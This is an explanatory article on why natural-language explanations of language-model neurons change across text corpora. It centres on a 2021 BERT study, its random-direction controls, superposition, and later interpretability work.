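# Language model neuron explanations that change across text domains and languages

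## What does it mean to explain a neuron by the text that activates it?

A neuron explanation is a short, plain-language description of what one small part of a neural network responds to, such as "song titles" or "text in French". Researchers have written such descriptions for language models since the mid-2010s, at first by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described how GPT-4 could write them instead, and provided explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The aim is to understand what happens inside a model, including whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, which its outputs alone may not reveal.

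Most explanations come from a researcher finding the passages on which the neuron is most active and naming what they have in common. The result depends on which text the researcher searched, so a neuron that seems to detect one thing in Wikipedia can seem to detect something else in novels. Research on this problem began with *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which reported it in Google's language model BERT.

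### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same word can be split in different ways. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Harvard" in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. It is one token after a space and two ("Har" and "vard") without one.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and any number the model computes along the way an activation. Activations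 change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

If one ignores attention, normalisation and constant offsets, an MLP layer does this to the residual-stream vector $h$ at one position:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns $h$ into a longer list, typically four times as long. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. ReLU, a simple choice of $\sigma$, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Finally, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer list, after $\sigma$, is one MLP unit. Its value is $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h)$, which is large when the residual stream points the same way as the unit's input weights $w_i$. The unit adds $a_i$ times a fixed output vector to the stream. Recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2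 use a gated version, in which each unit has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two results, but the idea is the same.

### Two things called a neuron

Researchers use the word "neuron" in both a broad and a narrow sense. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) apply it to any single dimension of any component's output, so each BERT layer outputs 768 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues reserve it for MLP units. The 2021 BERT work used the word for coordinates of the final layer's output vector, while OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 concern MLP units, so applying a result about "neurons" from one to the other requires an argument.

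*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that every layer takes its input from the residual stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another. Suppose we rotate everything that enters the stream by a matrix $R$ and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that takes input from it. Each MLP layer then receives $(W_{\text{in}}R^{-1})(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$, the same as before. The model behaves identically on every input, but each coordinate of the stream now holds a mixture of the old ones. So the architecture gives no reason why coordinate 221, rather than some other direction (any weighted combination of coordinates), should stand for something a person could name.

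This trick does not work for MLP units, because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. For example, applying ReLU to the inputs (1, −1) of two units gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. A set of axes is called a "privileged basis" when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with it. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the model represents and a person could recognise; the field has no agreed definition.) In MLP units, this encouragement arises because features that share a unit go through the same $\sigma$ and can interfere with each other, while a feature with its own unit varies freely.

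There is some evidence that this encouragement has an effect. Gurnee and colleagues looked for MLP units that pick out compound words such as "social security", and the best single units did so more accurately than the best random mixtures of units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of internal parts of Llama 3.1 8B that suffice for subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"). The sets of MLP units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity accounts for the gap.

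The contrast has limits. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with it, and often they don't. Residual-stream coordinates are also less interchangeable in practice than the rotation argument suggests. In large models, a few of them hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each coordinate separately. But a coordinate can be unusually large without having a meaning that fits in a phrase, so this is weak support for interpreting residual-stream coordinates one at a time.

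### From a corpus to an explanation

The procedure for explaining a neuron is the same for both kinds:

1. Choose a corpus, a particular collection of text such as Wikipedia sentences or GitHub files.
2. Run every passage through the model and record the neuron's value.
3. Sort the passages by that value.
4. Read the top ten or twenty.
5. Write down what they have in common.

Sajjad and colleagues describe an early use of this method from 2017, in which Kádár and colleagues read the 20 five-word snippets that most activated each neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues read the top ten sentences from corpora of roughly 59,000 to 204,000 sentences.

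Ranking whole passages in step 2 requires a rule for reducing a neuron's values to a single number, because an MLP neuron has a value at every token. Taking the highest value favours passages where one word activates the neuron strongly. Taking the average favours passages where the neuron is active throughout, but it loses detail. Gurnee and colleagues note that averages over French sentences don't show whether a neuron responds to French nouns or French verbs. The BERT work avoided this choice by using one vector per sentence, taken from a marker that BERT places before the text.

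Step 5 is the one that requires judgement. In the following invented example, someone runs five newspaper sentences through a model and records the highest value of one MLP unit in each.

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| The judge sentenced him to four years. | 9.1 |
| The court fined the bank two million euros. | 8.4 |
| The referee sent off two players. | 5.2 |
| The court reopens after Easter. | 0.3 |
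| It rained all week in Lisbon. | 0.0 |

If the researcher reads only the top two sentences, "courts", "court rulings" and "punishments" all fit. The sentence about Easter counts against "courts", because it mentions a court but the neuron stays near zero. The sentence about the referee favours "punishments", because a referee is not a court. The researcher would miss both of these sentences. In a real corpus, a researcher who reads only the top ten of 200,000 sentences leaves 99.995% unread.

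### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose the researcher settles on "punishments". A colleague could take this to mean that the neuron responds to punishments, that it responds only to punishments, or that the model uses the neuron to process punishments, so that altering it would change what the model writes about them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these claims. It treats an explanation as a set of strings ("years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001" and so on) and checks whether the neuron's value is above zero on all strings in the set and on no others. A separate test checks whether the model uses the neuron.

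Top-activating examples are evidence mainly for the claim that the neuron responds to punishments, and only for a weak form of it. If the top ten examples are all about punishment, they show that some sentences about punishment activate the neuron strongly. They don't show that such sentences generally do, because a sentence about punishment that leaves the neuron at zero will never appear at the top of the list. To test the general claim, the researcher has to collect sentences about punishment without regard to the neuron's activation, then measure its activation on each one.

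To show that the neuron responds *only* to punishments, the researcher needs to check a lot of text about other things, and to look at middling activations as well as the highest. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in the smallest model they studied from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. One early-layer neuron is active on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But in 16 of its top 20 passages from a corpus of 10 billion tokens, it is active on the same fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 passages would have written an explanation about German and missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

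The "all" and "only" claims can also fail separately. In the largest model they studied, the same team found a unit that is active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions, among other things, so "passive verbs" is an incomplete description of what activates it. Another unit is active on most kinds of verb but not on passive ones. How well "only" seems to hold also depends on the comparison text. One unit looked like a near-perfect detector of scientific paper titles when titles were compared with random other tokens, but by raw count titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

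The passages that most activate a neuron don't show whether or how the model uses it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. The top passages would look the same in both cases. Inspecting the output weights gives some evidence of a neuron's effect. Gurnee and colleagues did this for units that are active on sentence-ending punctuation and found that they raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lowercase ones. A more direct test is to change the neuron's value. Researchers can set it to zero (ablation) and see which predictions get worse, or replace its value on one input with its value from another. In Huang and colleagues' version of the second test, the model might process "The year after 2023 is" while the neuron holds the value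 it takes when the year is 2001. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2002.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, like the "Schönhe" unit, is polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. The distinction is partly subjective. Gurnee and colleagues would call a neuron for dice and poetry polysemantic, but not one for knives, forks and spoons, and they admit that "shared meaning" still lacks an objective definition. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe most neurons and attention heads in language models as polysemantic. They also warn that dependence on particular inputs can introduce bias, which is one reason their own method finds a neuron's components from its weights alone.

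A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. The 2022 paper on toy models demonstrates this with a tiny network that has to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features are always present, the network stores the two most important and drops the rest, but when they are rare, it stores more than two, with some interference.

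Something similar seems to happen in real models. Gurnee and colleagues show three Pythia units in the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many other phrases, some of them more strongly, but these phrases differ from unit to unit, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in their data. Superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. In the residual stream, for example, the choice of axes is close to arbitrary, so one would expect coordinates to mix several features even if there were enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

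### Same corpus or different corpus

Researchers often check an explanation on held-out text, meaning text that wasn't used to write it. OpenAI, for instance, scores explanations by having GPT-4 predict a neuron's values from the explanation alone. How much such a check shows depends on whether the held-out text comes from the same corpus or a different one. Suppose the researcher with the newspaper writes the label "punishments" from half its sentences, and the label also works on the other half. That is good evidence that the label was not a fluke of the ten sentences at the top. But if the neuron also reaches 9.8 on "Reduce the sauce by half" and the newspaper prints no recipes, the researcher will never discover this by reading more of the newspaper, and would discover it almost at once in a cookbook.

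Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This would barely hurt the model's performance, because the two kinds of text rarely mix and the residual stream can record which kind is present. Someone who had only GitHub files would explain all 100 neurons in terms of code and miss the romance features, and tests on new GitHub files would confirm those explanations. Someone who had only novels would make the opposite mistake, and new novels would likewise confirm it.

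That model is hypothetical, but explanations of real models may have the same problem. OpenAI cautions that even its high-scoring explanations describe a correlation and could do very poorly on text unlike the text they were based on. In BERT, neuron 221 seemed to concern the meanings of songs, but the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were quite different. What happens to explanations in general when the model stays the same and the corpus changes?

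## What did the 2021 study of BERT find?

Neuron 221 is one of the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for each sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked 164,246 questions from the website Quora by this number and read the top ones. The examples they print are all about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" or "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. A researcher who read only these questions would probably have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs".

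The team then ranked 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages by the activation of the same neuron in the same model. The top sentences included ones about Everton football club's talks over a new stadium, an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, and a new record contract for the band Queen. Each one opens with a date, so the label might be "historical events" or "sentences that begin with a date". In a third corpus, of online novels, the top sentences described people taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

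The paper calls this an "interpretability illusion," meaning a pattern that looks clear in one corpus and disappears in another. One odd neuron out of 768 would be weak evidence, so the team then measured how often people find such patterns and whether they find them only in neurons.

### How the study worked

The model was the standard smaller BERT, in the version that ignores capital letters, with no further training. The team ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through it:

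| Corpus | Text | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wiki | A random subset of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | A sample of sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

The team ranked sentences along a direction $v$ by the dot product $v \cdot e_s$, where $e_s$ is the vector for sentence $s$. For a neuron, $v$ has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the score is that coordinate of $e_s$. For a random direction, the score is a sum of the coordinates with random weights. The team left the sentence vectors at their original lengths, and found that rescaling them to the same length generally gave the same top sentences.

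Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random from the corpus. They recorded any pattern shared by at least three of the ten sentences and marked the sentences that fitted it. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase such as "coat of arms", or a similarity of form such as equal length. Two people annotated each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

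### What the annotators found

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average pattern size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The patterns included nested quotation marks, relationship advice, population statistics, Windows 8, school districts and flirtation. On average, nearly seven of the ten sentences in a top-activating set fitted the pattern, compared with about five in the random sets where people saw a pattern.

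The 14% figure for random sentences understates how readily individuals find patterns, because it counts only the sets where both annotators found one. Individual annotators found a pattern in a random set about a third of the time, which is the more relevant figure for a researcher who labels neurons alone.

The results also varied by corpus. Counting neurons and random directions together, both annotators found a pattern in 42 of the 46 top-activating sets from Quora and the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only 5 of the 12 from novels. These samples are small, but they suggest that the chance of finding any explanation depends partly on the corpus.

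To measure how patterns changed between corpora, the team pooled all the patterns annotators had recorded for each neuron, merged those that meant the same thing, and counted the distinct ones. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The team concludes that neuron 221 is not unusual and that the illusion occurs generally in BERT.

### Why the random directions matter

Without the random directions, 80% against 14% would look like good evidence that BERT's neurons have meanings. The annotation was blind, there was a baseline, and the gap was large. But nobody has any reason to think that BERT uses a randomly chosen direction for anything in particular, and the annotators found patterns there just as often. The patterns were also about the same size. So whatever produces them is not specific to neurons. (The authors point to the way the corpora and their sentences are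 arranged in BERT's vector space, and to people's readiness to see patterns.)

This problem is separate from the change between corpora. Suppose questions about songs had activated neuron 221 most strongly in all four corpora. The explanation would have been stable, but many random directions might also show stable patterns, so a researcher would still have no reason to single out coordinate 221 as a unit worth explaining. Testing on more corpora can reveal that an explanation is too narrow, but showing that the neuron is special requires comparing it with other directions.

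The control shows that a reader can't distinguish a neuron in this vector from an arbitrary direction by reading the top ten sentences for each. It does not show that the neurons are meaningless, because BERT's vectors contain a lot of information about sentences and a random mixture of coordinates can pick up some of it. The study also found some words that become steadily more or less common in all four corpora as a neuron's value rises.

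That is roughly what one would expect from the rotation argument for the residual stream. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported a similar result for image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They studied a network that classifies handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs. For each, they collected the images that most activated single units in the upper layers, and those with the highest values along random directions. The images in each group visibly had something in common, for single units and random directions alike. They judged this by eye, without blind annotators or a count. They also cautioned that such an analysis covers only a subset of possible inputs and does not explain what the network does on the rest. Bolukbasi and colleagues later ran into a similar problem with text.

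### How large was the sample?

It is unclear how many neurons the BERT study covered. According to the text, the team annotated 25 randomly selected neurons. But the breakdown by corpus lists 5 neuron sets from QQP, 8 from QNLI, 6 from Wiki and 6 from Books, for a total of 25 sets. Annotating 25 neurons in all four corpora would have produced 100.

The paper's count of annotations per annotator supports the same conclusion. A hundred neuron sets with two annotators each would need 200 annotations, and the random directions and random sentences would need another 124, but the six annotators' totals add up to only 204. So the 25 is almost certainly a count of neuron-and-corpus combinations, and the number of different neurons may be as low as eight, each read in about three corpora. Even then, 87 sets with two annotators each should give 174 annotations, not 204, and the paper does not explain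 the difference.

The number of neurons matters most for interpreting the figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron. If there were eight neurons, each examined in about three corpora, then nearly every new corpus led to a new explanation. If there were more neurons, each appeared in fewer corpora, and more of the 2.5 patterns must come from the same set of sentences. That could easily happen, since an annotator could record more than one pattern, and two annotators could describe the same ten sentences differently.

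The figure also lacks a baseline. The team did not report how many distinct patterns a neuron shows across two samples of the *same* corpus, or how many a random direction shows across the four corpora. They also did not break the figure down by pairs of corpora, which could have shown whether explanations agreed more often between the two corpora drawn from Wikipedia than between Wikipedia and novels. The study's best-known finding, that explanations change with the corpus, is therefore less well measured than the finding about random directions.

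The finding about random directions is also uncertain. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but standard 95% intervals calculated from its counts are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 6% to 31% for random sentences. Top-activating sentences clearly show patterns more often than random ones. But neurons could show patterns some 20 percentage points more or less often than random directions without the study detecting it. The intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat the sets as independent even though the annotators saw some of the same Quora sentences at the top of several directions.

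Several other choices limit how far the result reaches:

- The study covers one model and one vector per sentence. The team looked at layers 2 and 7 only informally, and believe that the illusion occurs there too.
- They read only the highest values. These coordinates typically range from about −1 to 1, so the most negative sentences might have been just as informative.
- The annotators knew the corpus. This was hard to avoid, since anyone can tell a Quora question from a line of a novel, but it may have led them to look for different things in each.
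- The neurons are coordinates of the final layer's output, not MLP units.

### How later researchers read the result

The study did not examine MLP units, but summaries can easily obscure this. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) includes the BERT study as one of seven papers on what feed-forward layers learn, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the study found the illusion in MLP units.

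Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, say the study concluded that none of the patterns found in individual corpora reflects what a neuron encodes. That is somewhat stronger than the study's own conclusion, which does not rule out directions that keep their meaning in all text.

Baeumel and colleagues ran their own experiment on the same BERT model without using a corpus. They sampled 924 neurons across all 12 layers, treating each coordinate of the MLP's output as a neuron, and used an optimisation procedure to construct the input that activates each one most. The constructed inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most activating real word. They also didn't resemble any particular word. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, on a scale where "sofa"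 and "couch" score 0.67 and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words generally can't express what a single neuron encodes.

This fits with the 2021 result, but I would not rely on the 3% because the constructed inputs lie in a different part of the vector space from real words, so BERT never receives anything like them in normal use. A neuron could respond to real text in a way that can be described and still have a much higher value on a constructed input.

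In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the random directions as much weight as the change between corpora. They conclude that in this setting a convincing description does not distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction, and they note that confidence intervals are missing. They take the 25 sets to be 25 coordinates, a reading the paper's wording encourages. They add that if descriptions depend on the corpus, this may explain some of the observations that led researchers to propose superposition, because a neuron can seem to have several unrelated meanings when people describe it from several unrelated corpora.

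### Has anyone replicated it?

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating the analysis with other sentence models, earlier layers and vectors for individual tokens. No one seems to have published a replication of the full design, with several corpora, random directions and blind annotators, in BERT or any other model. In December 2025, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* still described the choice of dataset as a previously overlooked part of explaining neurons.

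Researchers have repeated the comparison with random directions, though, including at the level of tokens. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the residual stream of small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each direction from five of the 20 passages that activated it most. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's values on ten other passages, half of them highly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between predicted and real values. Single coordinates scored no better than random directions.

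The scoring method could detect a difference, because features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to re-express the activations with few active units at a time) scored well above both, at least in the earlier layers. But all the passages came from one corpus of web text, so the experiment did not test whether explanations change between corpora.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive test and did find a small advantage for single coordinates. They examined the residual streams of 12 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 but not BERT. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most similar coordinate of another and measured how well the pairs correlated on new sentences. When they rotated one model's vectors at random and repeated the procedure, the average correlation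 fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs of models.

Single coordinates also correlated slightly more strongly than rotated ones with known properties of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant. The average difference was about 0.02 to 0.05. The best rotation the team found did much better than either. Residual-stream coordinates are therefore probably not quite arbitrary, but the difference is far too small to detect by comparing 25 sets with 33.

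The closest thing to a random-direction control for MLP units is the compound-word test by Gurnee and colleagues, in which single units did better than random mixtures. This suggests that the BERT result may not carry over to MLP units. However, Gurnee and colleagues searched for the unit that matched a known feature, while Bolukbasi and colleagues started from a unit and asked whether people saw a pattern. A random mixture of MLP units might still pass that easier test.

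Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, partly avoid the problem by choosing MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia for their output weights. One such neuron promotes the word "go". Because the weights are fixed, that description does not depend on a corpus, but it covers only what the neuron does to the output. To find out when the neuron is active, they still had to read its top 20 prompts, drawn from a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text.

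The BERT study also lacks an untrained model as a control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that explanations of sparse autoencoder features scored similarly whether the autoencoders were trained on Pythia models or on randomised versions of them. If that also holds for sentence vectors, some of the patterns in BERT's top-activating sentences may come from the text itself, because sentences with similar words can end up close together even in an untrained network.

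## Why can one neuron seem to encode different concepts in different corpora?

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the changing patterns they saw in BERT: different corpora occupy different parts of the model's vector space, nearby sentences in that space resemble each other, and people vary in how readily they see patterns. Under these explanations, a neuron need not represent any particular concept. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, instead interprets the results as showing that the neuron responds to several real features, and that each corpus reveals only the strongest one it contains.

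### Different corpora lie in different regions

The first cause is that each corpus covers only part of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along neuron 221 depend on which part that is. Countries on a map work the same way. The ten northernmost villages in Italy are in the Alps, and most people there speak German. The ten northernmost villages in Britain are in the Shetland islands. North is the same direction in both countries, but the villages furthest north are different because each country covers a different part of the map.

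The main evidence is that a linear classifier, which separates groups with flat boundaries, can identify which corpus a sentence came from using the sentence's vector. More recent work suggests that this also happens in models other than BERT. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that a language model's hidden states form a distinct cluster for each exam subject in the MMLU benchmark, and that these clusters persist through the layers. Its evidence is a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a method that can exaggerate the gaps between groups. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) also found that generative models separate queries by domain, and that fine-tuning barely changed the separation.

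However, a classifier can tell two corpora apart even if they don't differ along a given neuron. Spain and Britain are easy to distinguish by latitude, but they cover similar longitudes, so distinguishing them doesn't show which extends further east. To explain what happened with neuron 221, the corpora have to differ near the end of that neuron's activation range.

In a second, more direct measurement, the team compared the range of the ten highest activations in one corpus with the range in another, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of corpus pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of similarity, since it means that sentences from different corpora can have similar activations and still show different patterns. But if the corpora had the same distribution of activations, one would expect overlap in more than 90% of pairs. The ranges would then fail to overlap only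 if the ten sentences with the highest activations in the two corpora combined all came from one of them. The chance of this is $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.2%, for corpora of equal size, and about 8% for the largest and smallest corpora in the study.

In the other 62% of pairs, every top-ten sentence in one corpus has a higher activation than every top-ten sentence in the other. I think this is better evidence for the first cause than the classifier is, because it concerns the sentences at the ends of the directions, which are the ones people read. It still doesn't explain why the ten sentences at the end of a direction have something in common.

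### Nearby sentences are alike

The second possible cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction could then come from a group of similar sentences, and a reader would see a pattern. This would also explain why random directions did as well as neurons.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer a reason a network would arrange things this way in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress these lists into far fewer numbers and reconstruct the lists from those numbers. When the network had only 200 numbers to work with, it gave related words similar directions, so that verbs, names and sports terms formed clusters. The clusters weakened when it had 800, but reappeared when training penalised large weights,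 which is common practice for language models.

The clusters form because overlap between directions can help the network. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the network's reconstruction of "Christmas", which is usually correct. If BERT does something similar, a direction that points towards one sports term will point towards many of them. But this was a small network that compressed lists of words, and the clusters in BERT's sentence vectors may have formed differently.

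To test the idea in BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a locality score, $L$, as the overlap between two histograms of distances in the vector space. A higher score indicates that a direction's top sentences are closer together. The average was higher for meaningful directions, where annotators had seen a pattern, than for meaningless ones (0.026 versus 0.010), as the explanation predicts. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0004$).

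Both scores are tiny, however, since identical histograms would have an overlap of 1. The test shows that meaningful directions are more local than meaningless ones, but it doesn't show that their top sentences form a tight cluster. The difference was also not significant at the 5% level in either Wikipedia corpus alone.

The bigger problem is that the score doesn't distinguish a pattern that exists only in one cluster from one that exists everywhere, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. If a neuron responded to questions about songs in all text, its top sentences would be similar, BERT would presumably place them near each other, and $L$ would be high even though the neuron's meaning is stable.

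### Annotators differ

Each annotator's average number of recorded patterns per direction fell between 0.56 and 1.6, so the meanings found for a direction could depend on who read its sentences.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a minute or two to decide whether a single idea explained at least 80% of an MLP unit's strongest activations. One annotator accepted about 20% of the units in ordinary models, while the other two accepted about 40%. After talking to the stricter annotator, the team thought this person had been less willing to ignore small activations. All three accepted about 60% of the units in models with a modified activation function, so the gap between annotators also depended on the model.

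These differences can inflate the number of distinct patterns per neuron, especially if different people read the sentences from different corpora. But they can't explain why the sentences change from one corpus to another. Both strict and generous readers would notice that questions about songs have little to do with taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

### Do any directions keep their meaning?

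Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that a direction might reveal, and the map helps here too:

- A **global** concept varies steadily along the direction in every corpus. It gets colder as one travels north through Italy, and also through Britain.
- A **dataset-level** concept varies steadily along the direction in one corpus but not in others. Incomes rise as one travels north through Italy, but not through Britain.
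- A **local** concept belongs to one cluster of sentences, and the rest of the direction shows no trend. German is common in Italy's northernmost villages, but it doesn't become gradually more common on the way up from Sicily.

Top-activating examples can't distinguish these three possibilities, because each can produce ten similar sentences. So the team looked at the whole range of activations. They divided each corpus into five equal groups (quintiles) by a neuron's activation, from lowest to highest, and measured how often a given word occurred in each group. They then checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups.

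If the five frequencies were in random order, they would rise or fall at every step in 2 of the 120 possible orders, or about 1.7% of the time. In fact, 22.7% to 29.6% of neuron-word pairs showed such a steady trend, depending on the corpus. Neurons therefore carry a lot of information about which words a sentence contains, and not only at the extremes.

Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora, but the trends matched far more often than they would by chance, so the low figure doesn't show that global concepts hardly exist. If trends in the four corpora were independent, a word would move in the same direction in all four for only about 0.06% of pairs. The study found that 0.8% rose in all four and 0.8% fell in all four, for a total of 1.6%, more than 20 times as many.

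Among pairs with a steady trend in every corpus, more than four in five moved in the same direction in all four. If the directions were independent, about one in eight would be expected to do so. So some neurons do track something that carries over from questions to encyclopedia articles and novels.

It is hard to tell from these percentages how many neurons have a global meaning, because they count neuron-word pairs, and even a neuron with a perfectly global meaning would have no connection to most words. The test can also miss real but weak trends, since a pair fails if any two neighbouring groups are out of order in any corpus. On the other hand, a single neuron that followed a broad property, such as sentence length, might pass the test for dozens of common words.

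A global trend also doesn't determine which words will appear in the top ten sentences. In the larger Wikipedia corpus, the highest quintile contains about 40,000 sentences, and the top ten make up 0.02% of it. A word could become steadily more common across the quintiles and still be absent from those ten sentences. A neuron could therefore have a weak global meaning across most of its range and a striking local pattern at the top end.

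### Several features on one neuron

Nanda's account starts from the idea that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A direction usually has some component along any given neuron, which I will call the feature's loading on that neuron. If $f_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is present in a sentence and $c_j$ is its loading, the neuron's value is roughly

$$a = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + c_3 f_3 + \dots$$

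For an MLP unit, this sum is the input to the activation function. The loadings are fixed after training, but the features present depend on the text. If a corpus lacks the feature with the largest loading, a different feature appears at the top of the list.

Suppose neuron 221 has a loading of 5 for questions about what a song means, 3 for sentences that open with a date, and 2 for taking an object out of a container. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and that no sentence contains more than one.

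| Corpus | Features it contains | What fills the top ten | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs (5), dates (3) | Songs | 5 |
| Encyclopedia | Dates (3), objects (2) | Dates | 3 |
| Novels | Objects (2) | Objects | 2 |
| All three pooled | Songs (5), dates (3), objects (2) | Songs | 5 |

Three researchers, each using a different corpus, would each find one clear pattern and disagree about what the same neuron encodes. Pooling the corpora would not help much. If the pooled corpus had at least ten questions about songs, they would fill the top ten and leave out the other two features. To find those features, a researcher would have to read sentences with activations around 3 and 2.

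Real sentences can contain several features, and their effects add up. A sentence that opens with a date and describes someone taking a letter out of a bag would reach 3 + 2 = 5 and tie with the songs. Features can also vary in strength, so a sentence with the date feature at double strength would reach 6. Nanda thinks that taking the top examples from the model's training text partly addresses the illusion, but that a real problem remains. The example shows why, since the strongest feature comes first even in a complete corpus.

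### Why would unrelated features share a neuron?

Superposition is one reason, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes another that fits differences between corpora especially well. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. These features never occur together, and each one determines the next token.

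If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the model does not represent more features than it has neurons.

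Features of different kinds of text are good candidates for sharing a neuron because they rarely occur together. In "Towards Monosemanticity", one neuron in a one-layer model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

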